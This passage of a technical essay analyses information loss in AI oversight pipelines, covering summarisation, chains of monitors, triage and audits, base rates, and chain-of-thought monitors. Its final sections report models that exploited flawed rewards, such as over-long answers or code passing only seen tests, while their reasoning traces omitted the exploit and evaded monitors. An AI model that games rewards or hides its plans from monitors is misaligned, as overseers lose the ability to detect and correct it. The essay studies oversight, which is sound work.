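The nearest test to He and colleagues' comparison with more capable models is by Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They studied coding agents that replace their working history with a summary when it grows too long. Methods that discarded more, such as having the small Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary, cost some models up to 20 points on PaperBench, where agents try to replicate machine learning papers. Other models lost nothing. (They used only three papers, with two runs each.)

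Salle and colleagues attribute the mild losses to the agents' files staying on disk, where the agents can reread them. Rules given at the start of the task are not backed up this way. On a programming benchmark with three rules against cheating, the first summary dropped about one of the three on average. In real sessions with users, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. A later reviewer would need those instructions to check whether the agent disobeyed them.

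Other tests found larger losses. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took tasks that an agent reliably solved with its full history and replaced the history with a summary. The agent then succeeded in 46.0% to 68.5% of cases, depending on which model wrote the summary.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built small games with hidden rules so that notes about them could be checked fact by fact. In the games with the largest gaps, agents that received a 300-character note scored 0.72 to 0.92 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 5, than agents that received the full records of earlier play. Notes by two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, correctly stated 47% and 54% of the facts, although the games' designer had fitted every rule into the same space. The writers had seen the full records, which contained evidence for the missing rules. Liu's explanation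 is that they had not worked those rules out, and a reviewer likewise can't pass on a conclusion it hasn't reached.

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures loss by its effect on decisions. GPT-5.4-mini summarised company reports at about 4% of their length, and two other models judged whether the full text and the summary were good or bad news for the share price. For quarterly filings, the two answers differed in 31.5% of cases. Rereading the full text changed the answer in 7.0%, so most of the changes came from the summaries.

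The summaries kept the headline results but dropped many of the qualifications. Caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% in the summaries. When a decision changed because it was made from the summary instead of the full text, restoring the missing context reversed the change in 37% of cases, while adding the same number of other facts reversed it in 16–19%. Asking the summariser to keep qualifications cut the rate of changed decisions to 21.2%. Comparing summary and full-text decisions needs no answer key, so it is practical for real pipelines, but a changed decision isn't necessarily worse, because the full-text decision could also be wrong.

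Comparisons of this kind also mix two effects, because a summary omits information but also spares the reader a long text. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proposes estimating the second effect separately and adding it back to isolate the harm caused by the omissions. Unlike I(Y;X|T), which describes an ideal reader, the result describes the agent actually in use.

### Finding where a loss arose

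If a pipeline's final judgments are poor, its developers need to know whether to replace the first reviewer, change what it passes on, or replace the later reviewer. He and colleagues change one model at a time and compare the summaries with the documents. This can show that summaries are losing information, but not how much a different kind of output would have kept. Chu and Shen can separate losses caused by the message's form from failures to select the right information or to use it, because they know the exact probabilities and which facts are enough for an answer, but nobody knows these things for a real log.

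*Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) partly isolates the effect of the reader on more realistic tasks by giving different readers identical messages, so any difference in results must come from the readers. On a coding benchmark, the model GLM-5 identified the right target in 74% of cases, slightly more often than the reader with the best overall results, but chose both the right target and the right action in only 38%. It typically read something it should have edited, so a better first reviewer would do little to improve its results.

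Their results also include an exception to He and colleagues' advice to improve the compressor first. Replacing a 9-billion-parameter sender with an 80-billion-parameter one raised a small reader's accuracy from 56.5% to 77.5% on the coding benchmark. On a tool-use benchmark, where the reader already did well with no message, the same change lowered its accuracy from 91.7% to 65.3%.

Developers can also trace failures through stored messages. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) examined 292 software projects in which a coordinating model delegated the programming to another model. In 29 of them, the coordinator had a required field name but never passed it on. The benchmark counts these separately from cases where the coordinator never obtained the name and cases where the programming model received it but made a mistake. In one project, the programming model guessed at the name, and the resulting tool,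 meant to review contracts, never read the contract. The final output alone would not have shown which model was at fault.

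## Losses across several layers and in triage

The losses described so far mostly arose at one handoff, between the reader of a record and whoever came next. Longer pipelines have several handoffs, as when one model passes on another's verdict, a third summarizes it, and a person sees only the final version. Triage adds another kind of loss, because some cases never reach the later layers.

### Verdicts passed along a chain

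Suppose the coin verdict goes through several layers, starting with the reviewer who looks at the photograph, and each layer gets it the wrong way round 10% of the time. After two layers, the verdict is right if neither made a mistake (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%) or if both did (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%), for a total of 82%.

For longer chains it is easier to follow the margin, meaning the share of right verdicts minus the share of wrong ones. A layer that receives verdicts with margin m preserves 90% of them and reverses 10%, so it passes on a margin of 0.9m − 0.1m = 0.8m. The photograph starts with a margin of 1, so L layers leave 0.8^L, and the accuracy is

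(1 + 0.8^L)/2.

| Layers | Accuracy | Information about the coin (bits) | Upper limit, 0.64^L (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.531 | 0.640 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.320 | 0.410 |
| 3 | 75.6% | 0.198 | 0.262 |
| 5 | 66.4% | 0.079 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 55.4% | 0.008 | 0.012 |

Information can't increase from one layer to the next, by the ordinary data processing inequality. A strong data processing inequality also gives a minimum rate at which it falls. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) survey these inequalities in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*. Each noisy step has a contraction coefficient, the largest fraction of the incoming information that can pass through. For a yes/no layer that flips its input with probability δ, the coefficient is (1 − 2δ)², or 0.64 when δ is 10%. This limit holds whatever the information is about and however the earlier layers produced the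 input.

The last column of the table applies the 0.64 limit once per layer to the coin's 1 bit. The actual losses are somewhat larger. The first layer keeps 53% of the bit, the second keeps 60% of what it receives, and the third keeps 62%. The fraction approaches 64% as the verdicts get weaker, so the limit is nearly exact for weak signals but overestimates how much of a strong signal each layer keeps.

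Accuracy falls more slowly than information. It corresponds to total variation, which here is how much more often the last layer reports "heads" when the coin landed heads than when it landed tails. Polyanskiy and Wu show that each layer multiplies total variation by 1 − 2δ, or 0.8 here, the same factor by which the margin shrinks. After three layers, about three quarters of the verdicts are still right, although four fifths of the information is lost.

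A layer that copies the first verdict exactly has a coefficient of 1 and loses nothing. For steps with a finite number of inputs and outputs, the coefficient is below 1 whenever every two inputs have at least one possible output in common. Developers can therefore avoid much of the compounding by having each layer add its opinion to the earlier outputs instead of replacing them, so that the last reader still has the first verdict unchanged.

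Separate routes also help. Polyanskiy and Wu limit how much information can get through a network by imagining that each layer is deleted at random, here with probability 36%. The fraction of information that reaches the end can't exceed the probability that at least one unbroken path survives. This limit is 26% (0.64³) for one route of three layers, and 46% for two independent routes of three layers each whose verdicts reach the same reader.

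*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (Dexing Liu, 2026) reports that the consistency of data in agent pipelines fell from 100% with one step to 87.4% with two, 51.8% with five and 23.5% with ten. This decline is slightly faster than a constant rate would produce, since keeping 87.4% at each step after the first would have left about 58% after five steps and 30% after ten. These figures are weak evidence about other pipelines because the results varied widely between trials and the paper recommends its author's own engineering system as the remedy.

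### Trees of reviewers and long lines

In the coin chain, only the first reviewer saw a photograph. Suppose instead that three reviewers each have their own photograph of the same coin, and each is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. If they all send their verdicts to one centre, the majority verdict is right 97.2% of the time.

When the three reviewers work in a line, each one after the first combines their own photograph with a single verdict from the person before. The second reviewer's photograph and the incoming verdict are equally reliable, so when they conflict, the reviewer can only pick one, and accuracy stays at 90%. The same happens to the third reviewer. They can do somewhat better by planning ahead. If the second reviewer passes on "heads" only when both sources indicate heads, and the third reports "tails" only when both of theirs indicate tails, the final verdict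 is right 93.6% of the time, which is the best a line of three can do with one-word messages.

Engineers have studied such arrangements since the 1980s under the name "decentralised detection", mostly for networks of sensors. Each sensor makes an observation and sends a short message, and a centre decides between two hypotheses, such as "fault" and "no fault". When every sensor reports directly to the centre, the probability of error falls exponentially with the number of sensors. When the sensors form a long line and each passes a message to the next, the probability apparently falls more slowly than exponentially, even in cases where it approaches zero.

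In a tree, which lies between these arrangements, sensors report to intermediate nodes that report upwards. Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win (2008), in *Data Fusion Trees for Detection*, hold the rate of false alarms below a fixed limit and study how quickly the probability of missing a real fault falls as the network grows. They assume that the sensors' observations are independent given the truth, and that the number of levels stays bounded. If almost all the nodes are sensors at the bottom, the miss probability falls at the same exponential rate as when every sensor reports directly to the top, even if each intermediate node passes on only one bit.

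The reason is easiest to see with two intermediate nodes, each serving half of n sensors. Each node raises an alarm on its own judgment, and the centre raises one if either node does. To stay within the limit on false alarms, each node gets half of the allowance. The centre misses a fault only if both nodes miss it. If a group of n/2 sensors misses with a probability of about e^(−cn/2), for some constant c, then both groups miss with a probability of about

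e^(−cn/2) × e^(−cn/2) = e^(−cn),

which is what n sensors reporting directly would achieve.

Trees made of very small groups do worse. Tay and colleagues analyze a tree in which each intermediate node serves only two sensors and passes on one bit. With sensors that are right 90% of the time, their formulas give an exponent about 92% as large as with direct reports, so this tree would need only roughly 8% more sensors to reach the same very low miss rate.

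More is lost if false alarms must also become rarer as the network grows. Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win, in *Bayesian Detection in Bounded Height Tree Networks*, minimise the overall probability of error. Here the tree with two intermediate nodes is strictly worse than direct reporting, because mistakes by half the sensors can cause a false alarm if the centre responds to an alarm from either node, or a miss if it requires both. For trees where almost all nodes are at the bottom, the error exponent is still at least 1/2^(h−1) of its value for direct reporting, where h is the number of steps from the bottom to the centre. That is at least half with two steps and at least a quarter with three. The paper's evidence favours large groups under the lowest intermediate nodes and little branching above them.

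These results are about rates in very large networks, so we can infer little from them about a pipeline with three monitors. They also assume that every sensor independently observes evidence about the same hypothesis. But monitors built on the same model may make the same mistakes, and monitors that read different parts of a log can't back each other up if only one part contains evidence of tampering.

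### Agents that divide the work

Trees are much less favourable when each agent at the bottom holds something that the others lack. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, models a tree of agents that summarise findings for the agent above. An agent that receives b findings keeps each one with probability C × b^(−δ), where C is the chance of keeping a single finding that arrives alone, and δ measures how much crowding hurts. With N findings and k equal levels, each agent receives N^(1/k) of them. A finding has to survive k summaries, so the expected number that reach the top is

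N × (C × N^(−δ/k))^k = C^k × N^(1−δ).

Smaller groups reduce the crowding at each level but require more levels, and these two effects cancel exactly, leaving an extra factor of C for every added level. In this model, splitting the work can never increase the number of findings that reach the top.

Rong He estimated C from records of research agents by checking whether a search result reappeared in what the agent wrote next. In the 550 cases where a search returned a single result, the agent carried it forward 57.1% of the time. At that rate, a tree with two levels would keep 57.1% of what a single agent would keep, and one with three levels would keep 32.6%. These figures fall to 53.6% and 28.7% after allowing for agents that misunderstand their instructions.

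The loss in a review pipeline is probably smaller than these percentages. They count a search result as lost even when an agent ignores it because it is irrelevant, and a monitor writes its report more deliberately than an agent writes its next turn. The model also doesn't account for repetition. A pattern that appears in fifty interactions can survive even if the summaries omit forty of them.

Adding levels also has benefits. The agent at the top reads fewer items, so it has fewer chances to absorb a false one and costs less to run. Rong He estimates that once a task has about 400 findings, two levels deliver more than one level does for the same spending.

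The agents' results can also be checked before they are combined. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, using the same prompts, tools and computing budgets. Teams of independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while teams with a central coordinator that checked their outputs amplified them by a factor of 4.4.

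*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple explanation. Suppose n agents do separate subtasks, each goes wrong with probability p, and the whole task fails if any error survives. The probability of failure is then 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most np. A coordinator that catches a fraction d of the errors lowers this upper bound to n(1 − d)p. To account for the whole difference between 17.2 and 4.4, the coordinator would have to catch about three quarters of the errors.

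The model fits the measurements only loosely. It would take at least 18 agents to produce a figure of 17.2, and Kim and colleagues count errors in the agents' working traces, not failed tasks. An agent that fails 10% of its tasks could fail at most 10 times as often. The effects on finished tasks were mixed. The best team result was a relative gain of 80.8% over a single agent, on financial questions that divide easily into parts. On planning problems, where each step has to respect the earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

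### Cases that never arrive

In triage, a case that the first layer clears usually goes no further. When it stops there, the later layers do nothing with it whether or not the agent misbehaved, so their skill makes no difference.

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 logs involve tampering. A triage monitor flags 80 of the 100, and the second layer recognises tampering in 95% of the bad logs it receives, so the pipeline catches 76. Even a perfect second layer would catch only 80. If the triage monitor flagged 90 instead and the second layer stayed the same, the pipeline would catch 85.5.

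Evaluating the second layer only on the cases it receives would give a success rate of 95%, which leaves out the 20 logs that never reached it. Someone has to read cases that triage cleared to find those logs.

A random audit can recover some of the bad logs that the triage monitor clears. Suppose the monitor also flags 2% of the 9,900 innocent logs, or 198 of them. It then clears 9,722 logs, and auditors read a random 5% of these, or 486. On average they will read one of the 20 bad logs the monitor missed, so the pipeline now catches about 77 instead of 76. Raising the monitor's catch rate from 80% to 81% would give the same gain. The auditors read 486 logs to find one more case, while the second layer finds its 76 by reading only 278.

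An audit is more useful for estimating how many bad logs the triage monitor missed. In a 5% sample, each bad log found represents about 20 among all the cleared logs, but with so few bad logs, the estimate is very rough. If the monitor missed 20 bad logs, the chance that the audit finds none of them is 0.95^20, or 36%. Even if the monitor had flagged 80 bad logs and missed 58, a catch rate of 58%, an audit of this size would find none of the missed logs about one time in twenty.

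With a million logs and the same rates, a 5% audit would find about 100 of the 2,000 missed cases, and the estimated miss rate would usually fall between 17% and 23%. Precision depends on the number of bad cases found, so a smaller percentage can be enough when there are many logs. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, a 5% audit of those cleared would have required reading about 24 million more, over twice the number flagged. A random sample of 100,000 would be much less work, but if it contained no bad cases, there could still be around 14,000 among the transcripts that the first scan cleared.

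All these figures hold only if the auditors recognise a bad case when they read one. If the auditor is a model that misses the same kinds of bad case as the triage monitor, the audit will find few of the monitor's misses and the estimated miss rate will be too low.

GovAI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic usually test their monitoring with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions. Since the testers know how many bad cases they put in, they can measure a catch rate without reading thousands of harmless logs. But that rate applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought to write, whereas a random audit samples what the agents did, including things nobody anticipated. Neither method covers activity that never enters the pipeline, for example because nobody recorded it.

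### Requiring agreement or giving a second chance

Triage followed by review catches a bad case only if both layers recognise it. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz call this arrangement a hierarchy and compare it with a "polyarchy", in which one decision-maker can approve a project that another has rejected. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), they give the arithmetic for two decision-makers. If each independently approves a certain kind of project with probability p, a hierarchy approves it with probability p² and a polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). A hierarchy therefore rejects more good projects than a polyarchy but accepts fewer bad ones.

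In monitoring, raising an alarm corresponds to approving a project. Suppose two reviewers each independently flag 90% of the logs with tampering and 10% of the clean ones. If an alarm requires both flags, they catch 81% of the tampering and raise false alarms on 1% of the clean logs. If one flag is enough, they catch 99% but raise false alarms on 19%.

In the example of 10,000 logs, the second-chance rule catches 18 more cases of tampering and produces 1,782 more false alarms, or 99 for each extra catch. The rule is worth using only if missing a case is more than 99 times as bad as investigating a false alarm. That might be true of an attempt to copy a model's weights out of the company but not of tampering with tests. The rule also requires each reviewer to read every log the other cleared. A 5% random audit gives a small share of those logs a second chance.

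Four reviewers can combine the two rules by working in two pairs. A pair raises an alarm only if both members agree, and an alarm from either pair is enough to act on. With the same 90% and 10% rates, this catches 96.4% of the tampering and raises false alarms on 2.0% of the innocent logs. The method requires up to four readings per log, and these figures assume that the reviewers make independent mistakes.

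In principle this can continue to any level of reliability. *Fallibility in Human Organizations* (Sah, 1991) discusses a theorem by Moore and Shannon that a system of unreliable components can become completely reliable if it has enough of them. Sah points out that this requires infinitely many components, which to an economist means an infinite cost.

### Two layered systems

*Tiered Agentic Oversight*, the medical system with agents in the roles of nurse, physician and specialist, uses both rules. A single agent can propose moving a case up a tier, but the higher tier can refuse it and send it back. The agent that makes the final decision receives the original case along with the other agents' opinions, so it can consider details the lower tiers left out.

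With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the system chose the response that matched the specified ethical priorities in 62.0% of medical triage scenarios, compared with 57.1% for the best alternatives. On a test of difficult medical prompts, it scored 64.6%, compared with 60.6% for a debate between models. It led by about one point on two other benchmarks, less than the reported variation in its scores.

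The researchers also removed one tier at a time. Removing the lowest tier reduced safety the most and removing the highest reduced it the least, though the comparison is slightly uneven because the lowest tier had three agents and the highest had one. A more convincing test varied where the strongest models were placed. Putting them in the lowest tier, with weaker models above, was nearly as safe as using them everywhere, while the reverse order was less safe. The triage arithmetic also favors putting strong models in the lowest tier, because a strong model at the top can't help with a case that a weak one has already settled.

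The system's requests for human review often came with confidence above 0.90 in cases that the agents rated as high or critical risk. This is sensible if a mistake would be very harmful, even when one is unlikely. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%. The clinicians had their own medical knowledge, so this gain may not have come from the agents' outputs.

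Anthropic's two-stage summaries of computer use are closer to a pure chain. Sumers and colleagues report that staff compared the first-stage summaries, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the original interactions. The staff judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. A summary could pass with minor deficiencies.

These are good results for a model from 2024, but they are averages over a varied sample of interactions. If 1% of the interactions were harmful, a summariser could omit the crucial detail from every harmful one and still score 99% for completeness. Completeness measured only on harmful interactions would be more useful for oversight.

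The second stage, which combines a user's summaries into one report, is harder to check because it draws more abstract conclusions. It should work best for harms that involve repeated acts. A click farm, which generates fake clicks on advertisements, leaves similar traces in hundreds of interactions, so the report can describe it correctly even if many summaries are poor. But the report will miss a single harmful request among hundreds of ordinary ones if either stage leaves it out.

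Written summaries have an advantage over a fixed classifier's scores. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, although its list of harms did not explicitly include them. However, reviewers checked the original interactions only after a worrying report, so they could correct false accusations but not find violations by users whose reports looked harmless.

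## What more computation and more knowledge can extract from the same output

Real reviewers fall short of the limit I(Y;T), so more computation can help them a great deal even if nobody reopens the record. Knowledge from other sources can do the same.

### Information a limited reader can use

Suppose the small monitor encrypts its verdict. It picks a random even number if the agent tampered with the tests, or a random odd number if it didn't, and encrypts that number with RSA. This widely used method has a public key for encrypting and a private key for decrypting. In a toy version, the public key is the pair 33 and 3. To encrypt the number 4, the monitor cubes it, divides the result by 33 and passes on the remainder, 31. The private key is 7. Raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, which is even, so the verdict is that the agent tampered.

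The reader can work out the private key from the factors of 33, which are easy to find. Real keys use a number hundreds of digits long, and a reader with ordinary computers has no practical way to factor it. If tampering is as likely as not, the encrypted and decrypted numbers each carry 1 bit of information about Y. The ordinary reader can use practically none of that bit until the number is decrypted, and then can use all of it.

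Encrypted messages are also the leading example of Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They restrict the reader to a set V of prediction rules, such as those that a particular kind of model can carry out. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is the average log loss of the best rule in the set:

H_V(Y|T) = the minimum, over rules f in V, of the average of log(1/f(Y|T)),

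where f(Y|T) is the probability that the rule gave to what turned out to be true. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for a reader who receives nothing. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(T → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T).

If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals the mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require that the reader can always ignore T, so usable information is never negative.

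Processing can raise usable information by putting the answer in a form that the reader's existing rules can handle. Suppose the first output for the order of one of two connector types lists both the type ordered and the type delivered. The list contains 1 bit of information about whether they match, but a hurried reader who looks at only one of the two types can't tell, so the usable information for that reader is zero. If an earlier step compares the two and writes "match" or "no match", the same reader gets the full bit.

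Usable information is also easier to measure. Xu and colleagues prove that a sample of cases gives a reliable estimate of it as long as the set of rules isn't too complex. A developer can therefore measure what a given type of reader gets from a monitor's summaries, though not what an ideal reader would get.

### Whether this breaks the inequality

Xu and colleagues describe their result as a violation of the data processing inequality, which is true for usable information. Mutual information still obeys the inequality, because a reader with unlimited computation could factor the key.

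Nottingham, in a blog post replying to this work, argues that outside information slips in when somebody chooses how to process the data. A reader who tries every possible key must know what ordinary language looks like to recognise the right one, and a trained model learned its way of processing from a mass of data that appears nowhere in the equations. (The post's author is not trained in the field and professes high uncertainty.)

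The objection doesn't work against RSA, since a reader can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors. It works better against trained models, because a strong model that recognises a familiar trick in a short summary is drawing on thousands of other cases as well as on the summary.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that computation creates information for observers with limited computing power, and they propose a measure of the structure such observers can learn. They cite AlphaZero, a program that learned superhuman play from the rules of board games and its own practice, with no human games. Enough computation can find good chess moves without new data because the rules determine which moves are good, but it can't establish whether an agent edited a test file from a summary that doesn't mention the edit.

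### When an earlier step helps a trained reader

An ideal reader knows how records relate to the truth, but a trained classifier has to learn this from examples. Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* that this difference alone can make an earlier processing step worthwhile.

In the model, every record is a list of d numbers. Records of one class scatter around an average μ and records of the other around −μ, with the same amount of random noise, σ, in each number. The classifier estimates the two averages from N labelled examples of each class and assigns each new record to the class whose average is nearer. With unlimited examples, it would be the best possible classifier. The processing step shortens each record to k numbers, keeping the whole difference between the classes and discarding some of the noise.

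Without this step, the probability of error is approximately

Q(√S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²))),

where S = ‖μ‖²/σ² measures how well separated the classes are, and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With the step, k replaces d and nothing else changes. Since k is smaller, the error falls for every finite N.

For records of 2,000 numbers shortened to 1,000, with √S = 1.5 and 100 examples of each class, the formula gives an error of 26.1% without the step and 20.2% with it. With 5,000 examples of each class, the errors are 7.5% and 7.1%. Both approach 6.7%, the lowest error any processing can achieve.

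Turgeman and Tirer found a similar pattern with noisy photographs. Removing the noise before classification helped, and the relative gain first grew and then shrank as they added labelled examples. They had trained the noise remover on 15,000 clean images that the classifier never saw, which could count as outside knowledge, but one trained without clean images gave similar results. Compressing each photograph into 256 numbers before classification also helped.

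Overseers usually have few labelled examples, because confirmed cases of misconduct are rare. Stripping routine material from the logs might therefore help a monitor trained on fifty confirmed cases but do little for one trained on fifty thousand. In the theoretical model, software can learn from unlabelled records what to strip, because the difference between the classes is the only pattern in them besides noise. In real logs, though, the most prominent pattern might be the difference between programming languages, and software that kept that pattern could discard the signs of tampering.

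### One model or several at the same budget

A language model is also a limited reader of long texts, so dividing the reading among several models could help even though their messages can't add information. Tran and Kiela tested this with larger thinking budgets than the 100 and 500 tokens described earlier. With up to 2,000 tokens, a single model averaged 42.1% correct and a sequence of agents averaged 38.9%. With up to 10,000 tokens, the averages were 42.6% and 38.7%.

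Longer thinking soon stopped helping. The single model had already reached 41.8% with a budget of 1,000 tokens. But these budgets were upper limits, and the models often stopped well short of them. The models date from 2025, but the single model usually kept a slight lead in a further test across several versions of Gemini with no limit on thinking.

To see when splitting the work across a sequence of agents helps, Tran and Kiela damaged the text before the model Qwen3-30B read it. With 30% of the tokens masked or replaced by random ones, the single model did better. With 70% masked or replaced, the agents did better, most clearly when random tokens replaced real ones. When Tran and Kiela deleted tokens instead, the single model was slightly ahead even at the highest level of deletion, and when they added irrelevant sentences, the agents never outperformed it.

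The theory allows agents to outperform a single model if that model uses an intact text badly. In the experiment, the text itself was damaged, so an ideal single reader would still have done at least as well as the agents. The agents' advantage must therefore come from making better use of the same damaged text. With a 200,000-token log, the practical question is how badly a single model reads it. A developer can test this by planting known facts in the log.

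In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) objects to using the inequality to predict which arrangement performs better. If all the agents have the same text, their messages add no information about the answer, but neither does a single long chain of thought. Both use computation, and the inequality doesn't show which works better with the same number of tokens.

*PACE* also reanalyses 96 comparisons from Tran and Kiela's results. The multi-agent systems averaged 0.7 points below the single model. Without the sequence of agents, which *PACE* classes as a form of longer thinking, the remaining systems, whose agents criticise one another's answers, averaged 0.2 points above it. This small lead depends on the 100-token budget, at which the single model hardly reasoned. From 500 tokens upwards, these systems scored 1.4 points below the single model, based on Tran and Kiela's averages.

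### Knowledge that completes the output

More computation cannot replace missing side knowledge. Suppose a monitor reports only whether today's test result differs from yesterday's. Let Y be today's result and K yesterday's, each independent of the other and equally likely to be a pass or a fail. The report T is then the exclusive-or of Y and K, which shows whether they differ.

| Yesterday (K) | Today (Y) | Report (T) |
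|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Same |
| Pass | Fail | Different |
| Fail | Pass | Different |
| Fail | Fail | Same |

A reader who hears only "different" is left with two equally likely rows, one with a pass today and one with a fail, so I(Y;T) = 0. Yesterday's result is equally uninformative on its own. With both, only one row remains:

I(Y;T,K) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;K|T) = 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

More computation can recover information that the output implies, but recovering anything else takes more knowledge. An RSA public key implies the private key, so a reader with enough computing power can work out the private key without further information. But suppose a report says only that today's result is "different" from yesterday's, and there are two equally likely results. The word "different" doesn't imply what yesterday's result was, so even the most capable model could guess today's result no better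 than a coin toss, while a clerk who had yesterday's result would always be right.

Side knowledge can also appear worthless until it is complete. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an example in which the answer is the exclusive-or of three independent fair bits, so any two of them carry no information about it. An overseer who tested the bits one at a time or in pairs would discard all three.

### Correcting a verdict with the base rate

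More ordinary knowledge is often enough to change a decision. Suppose that 1% of logs involve tampering and that a reviewer is right 90% of the time, on bad and clean logs alike. Of 10,000 logs, 100 are bad and the reviewer calls 90 of them bad. The reviewer also calls 990 of the 9,900 clean logs bad. A "bad" verdict is therefore right in

90/(90 + 990) = 8.3%

of cases. Without opening a log, a reader who knows this can see that a "bad" verdict is far more likely to be wrong than right. Following every verdict would give 90% accuracy, and calling every log clean would give 99%.

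The correction is quick to calculate with odds. Before the verdict, the odds of tampering are 1 to 99. The verdict "bad" is nine times as likely for a bad log as for a clean one, so the odds become 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. After a "bad" verdict, tampering is more likely than not only if the base rate is above 10%. The verdict also provides only about 0.025 bits of information, compared with 0.531 bits for an equally accurate reviewer's verdict about the coin.

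The engineer still has reason to check the flagged logs, because they are over eight times as likely to be bad as the average log. If missing a bad log does more than 11 times as much harm as investigating a false alarm, the engineer should look at every flagged log.

Learning the overall base rate only brings a reader closer to the limit, but learning the rate for a particular kind of case can raise the limit. If one newly installed agent tampers in 20% of its logs, and the reviewer is as accurate on these logs as on others, a "bad" verdict on one of them is right 69% of the time.

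Base rates matter just as much when the judge is a language model. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for bad citations, calculates that if 2% of citations were bad, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right. A flag would therefore roughly double the odds that a citation was bad, from 1:49 to 1:24. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical actions before they occur, calls a monitor informative if it catches at least three quarters of such cases and at least 70% of its flags would be right at a base rate of 8%. To meet that standard, a monitor that caught exactly three quarters of the cases could flag no more than about 2.8% of the innocent ones.

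A reader who doesn't know the base rate can estimate it from a large number of verdicts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses a standard correction, named after Rogan and Gladen:

base rate = (share flagged − f)/(r − f),

where r is the share of bad cases the reviewer flags and f the share of clean ones. In the example, the reviewer calls 10.8% of the logs bad, and (0.108 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) gives back the 1%. The estimate is sensitive to f. Someone who believed that f was 9% instead of 10% would get 2.2%, more than double the true rate. And while the correction gives the number of bad logs, it doesn't show which of the 1,080 flags are the 90 correct ones.

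### Reasoning traces as a first output

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and passing on this reasoning trace (or "chain of thought") gives later readers more information. In Tran and Kiela's tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a sequence of agents was right and a single model wrong on 72 questions. In 9 of these, the right answer appeared in the single model's reasoning but not in its final answer.

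Most research on traces examines whether they reveal misbehaviour by the model that wrote them. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass their input through the same layers repeatedly, and finds that monitors do much worse when they see only the final answer than when they see the reasoning. In several hand-picked examples, the reasoning explicitly linked the answer to a hint in the prompt, but the final answer didn't mention the hint.

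*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) analyses a monitor that reads a task and a model's trace and predicts a property of the model's output, such as whether its code cheats. If the trace adds I nats of information about this property beyond what the task reveals, it can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I). A trace that adds 0.02 nats can therefore raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

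Real monitors fall short of the ideal one, and Anwar and colleagues divide the shortfall in two. The *information gap* is the monitor's error in predicting what the model will do after writing the trace. The *elicitation error* is its error in judging the output, which it would make even if it could see the output. Suppose a trace contains the words "handle these tests the usual way", and this model's usual way is to write the expected answers directly into the code. A monitor that doesn't know the model's habits has an information gap. One that knows them but doesn't regard them as cheating makes an elicitation error. Each is an average extra log loss from using the wrong probabilities, and the monitor's accuracy is within

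√(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

of the ideal.

The information gap and elicitation error are both faults of the reader, unlike information loss, which remains even for an ideal reader. Examples of the model's past behaviour can narrow the information gap, and using the model to monitor itself removes it in theory. More capacity or computation can reduce elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, which aren't good at hiding messages in their reasoning.

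The property in this analysis depends only on the task and the output, so a monitor that could see both and had unlimited computing power would gain nothing from the trace. Traces help real monitors because a plan to cheat is easier to recognise in plain English than in the finished code. This is another case where usable information differs from mutual information.

### Traces that leave out what matters

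*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores traces on legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the trace contains everything needed to reach the output). Several frontier models scored well on both. But a legible trace can still leave out the important part. In one of Anwar and colleagues' experiments, a model could earn full reward for code that passed only the tests it had seen. After training, its traces scored 4.0 out of 4 for legibility and 0.8 for coverage.

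Nobody had penalised that model for revealing its plans. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found something similar after training models with flawed rewards. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the training rewarded answers that exceeded it. The models wrote answers up to three times too long, while their traces mostly discussed how to stay within the limit. Across three tasks, a monitor that read the prompt and the trace flagged only 18% of the runs in which the model exploited the reward. Analysing a trace for longer can't recover a plan that isn't in it, but anyone with the answer could have found that it was too long by counting the words.

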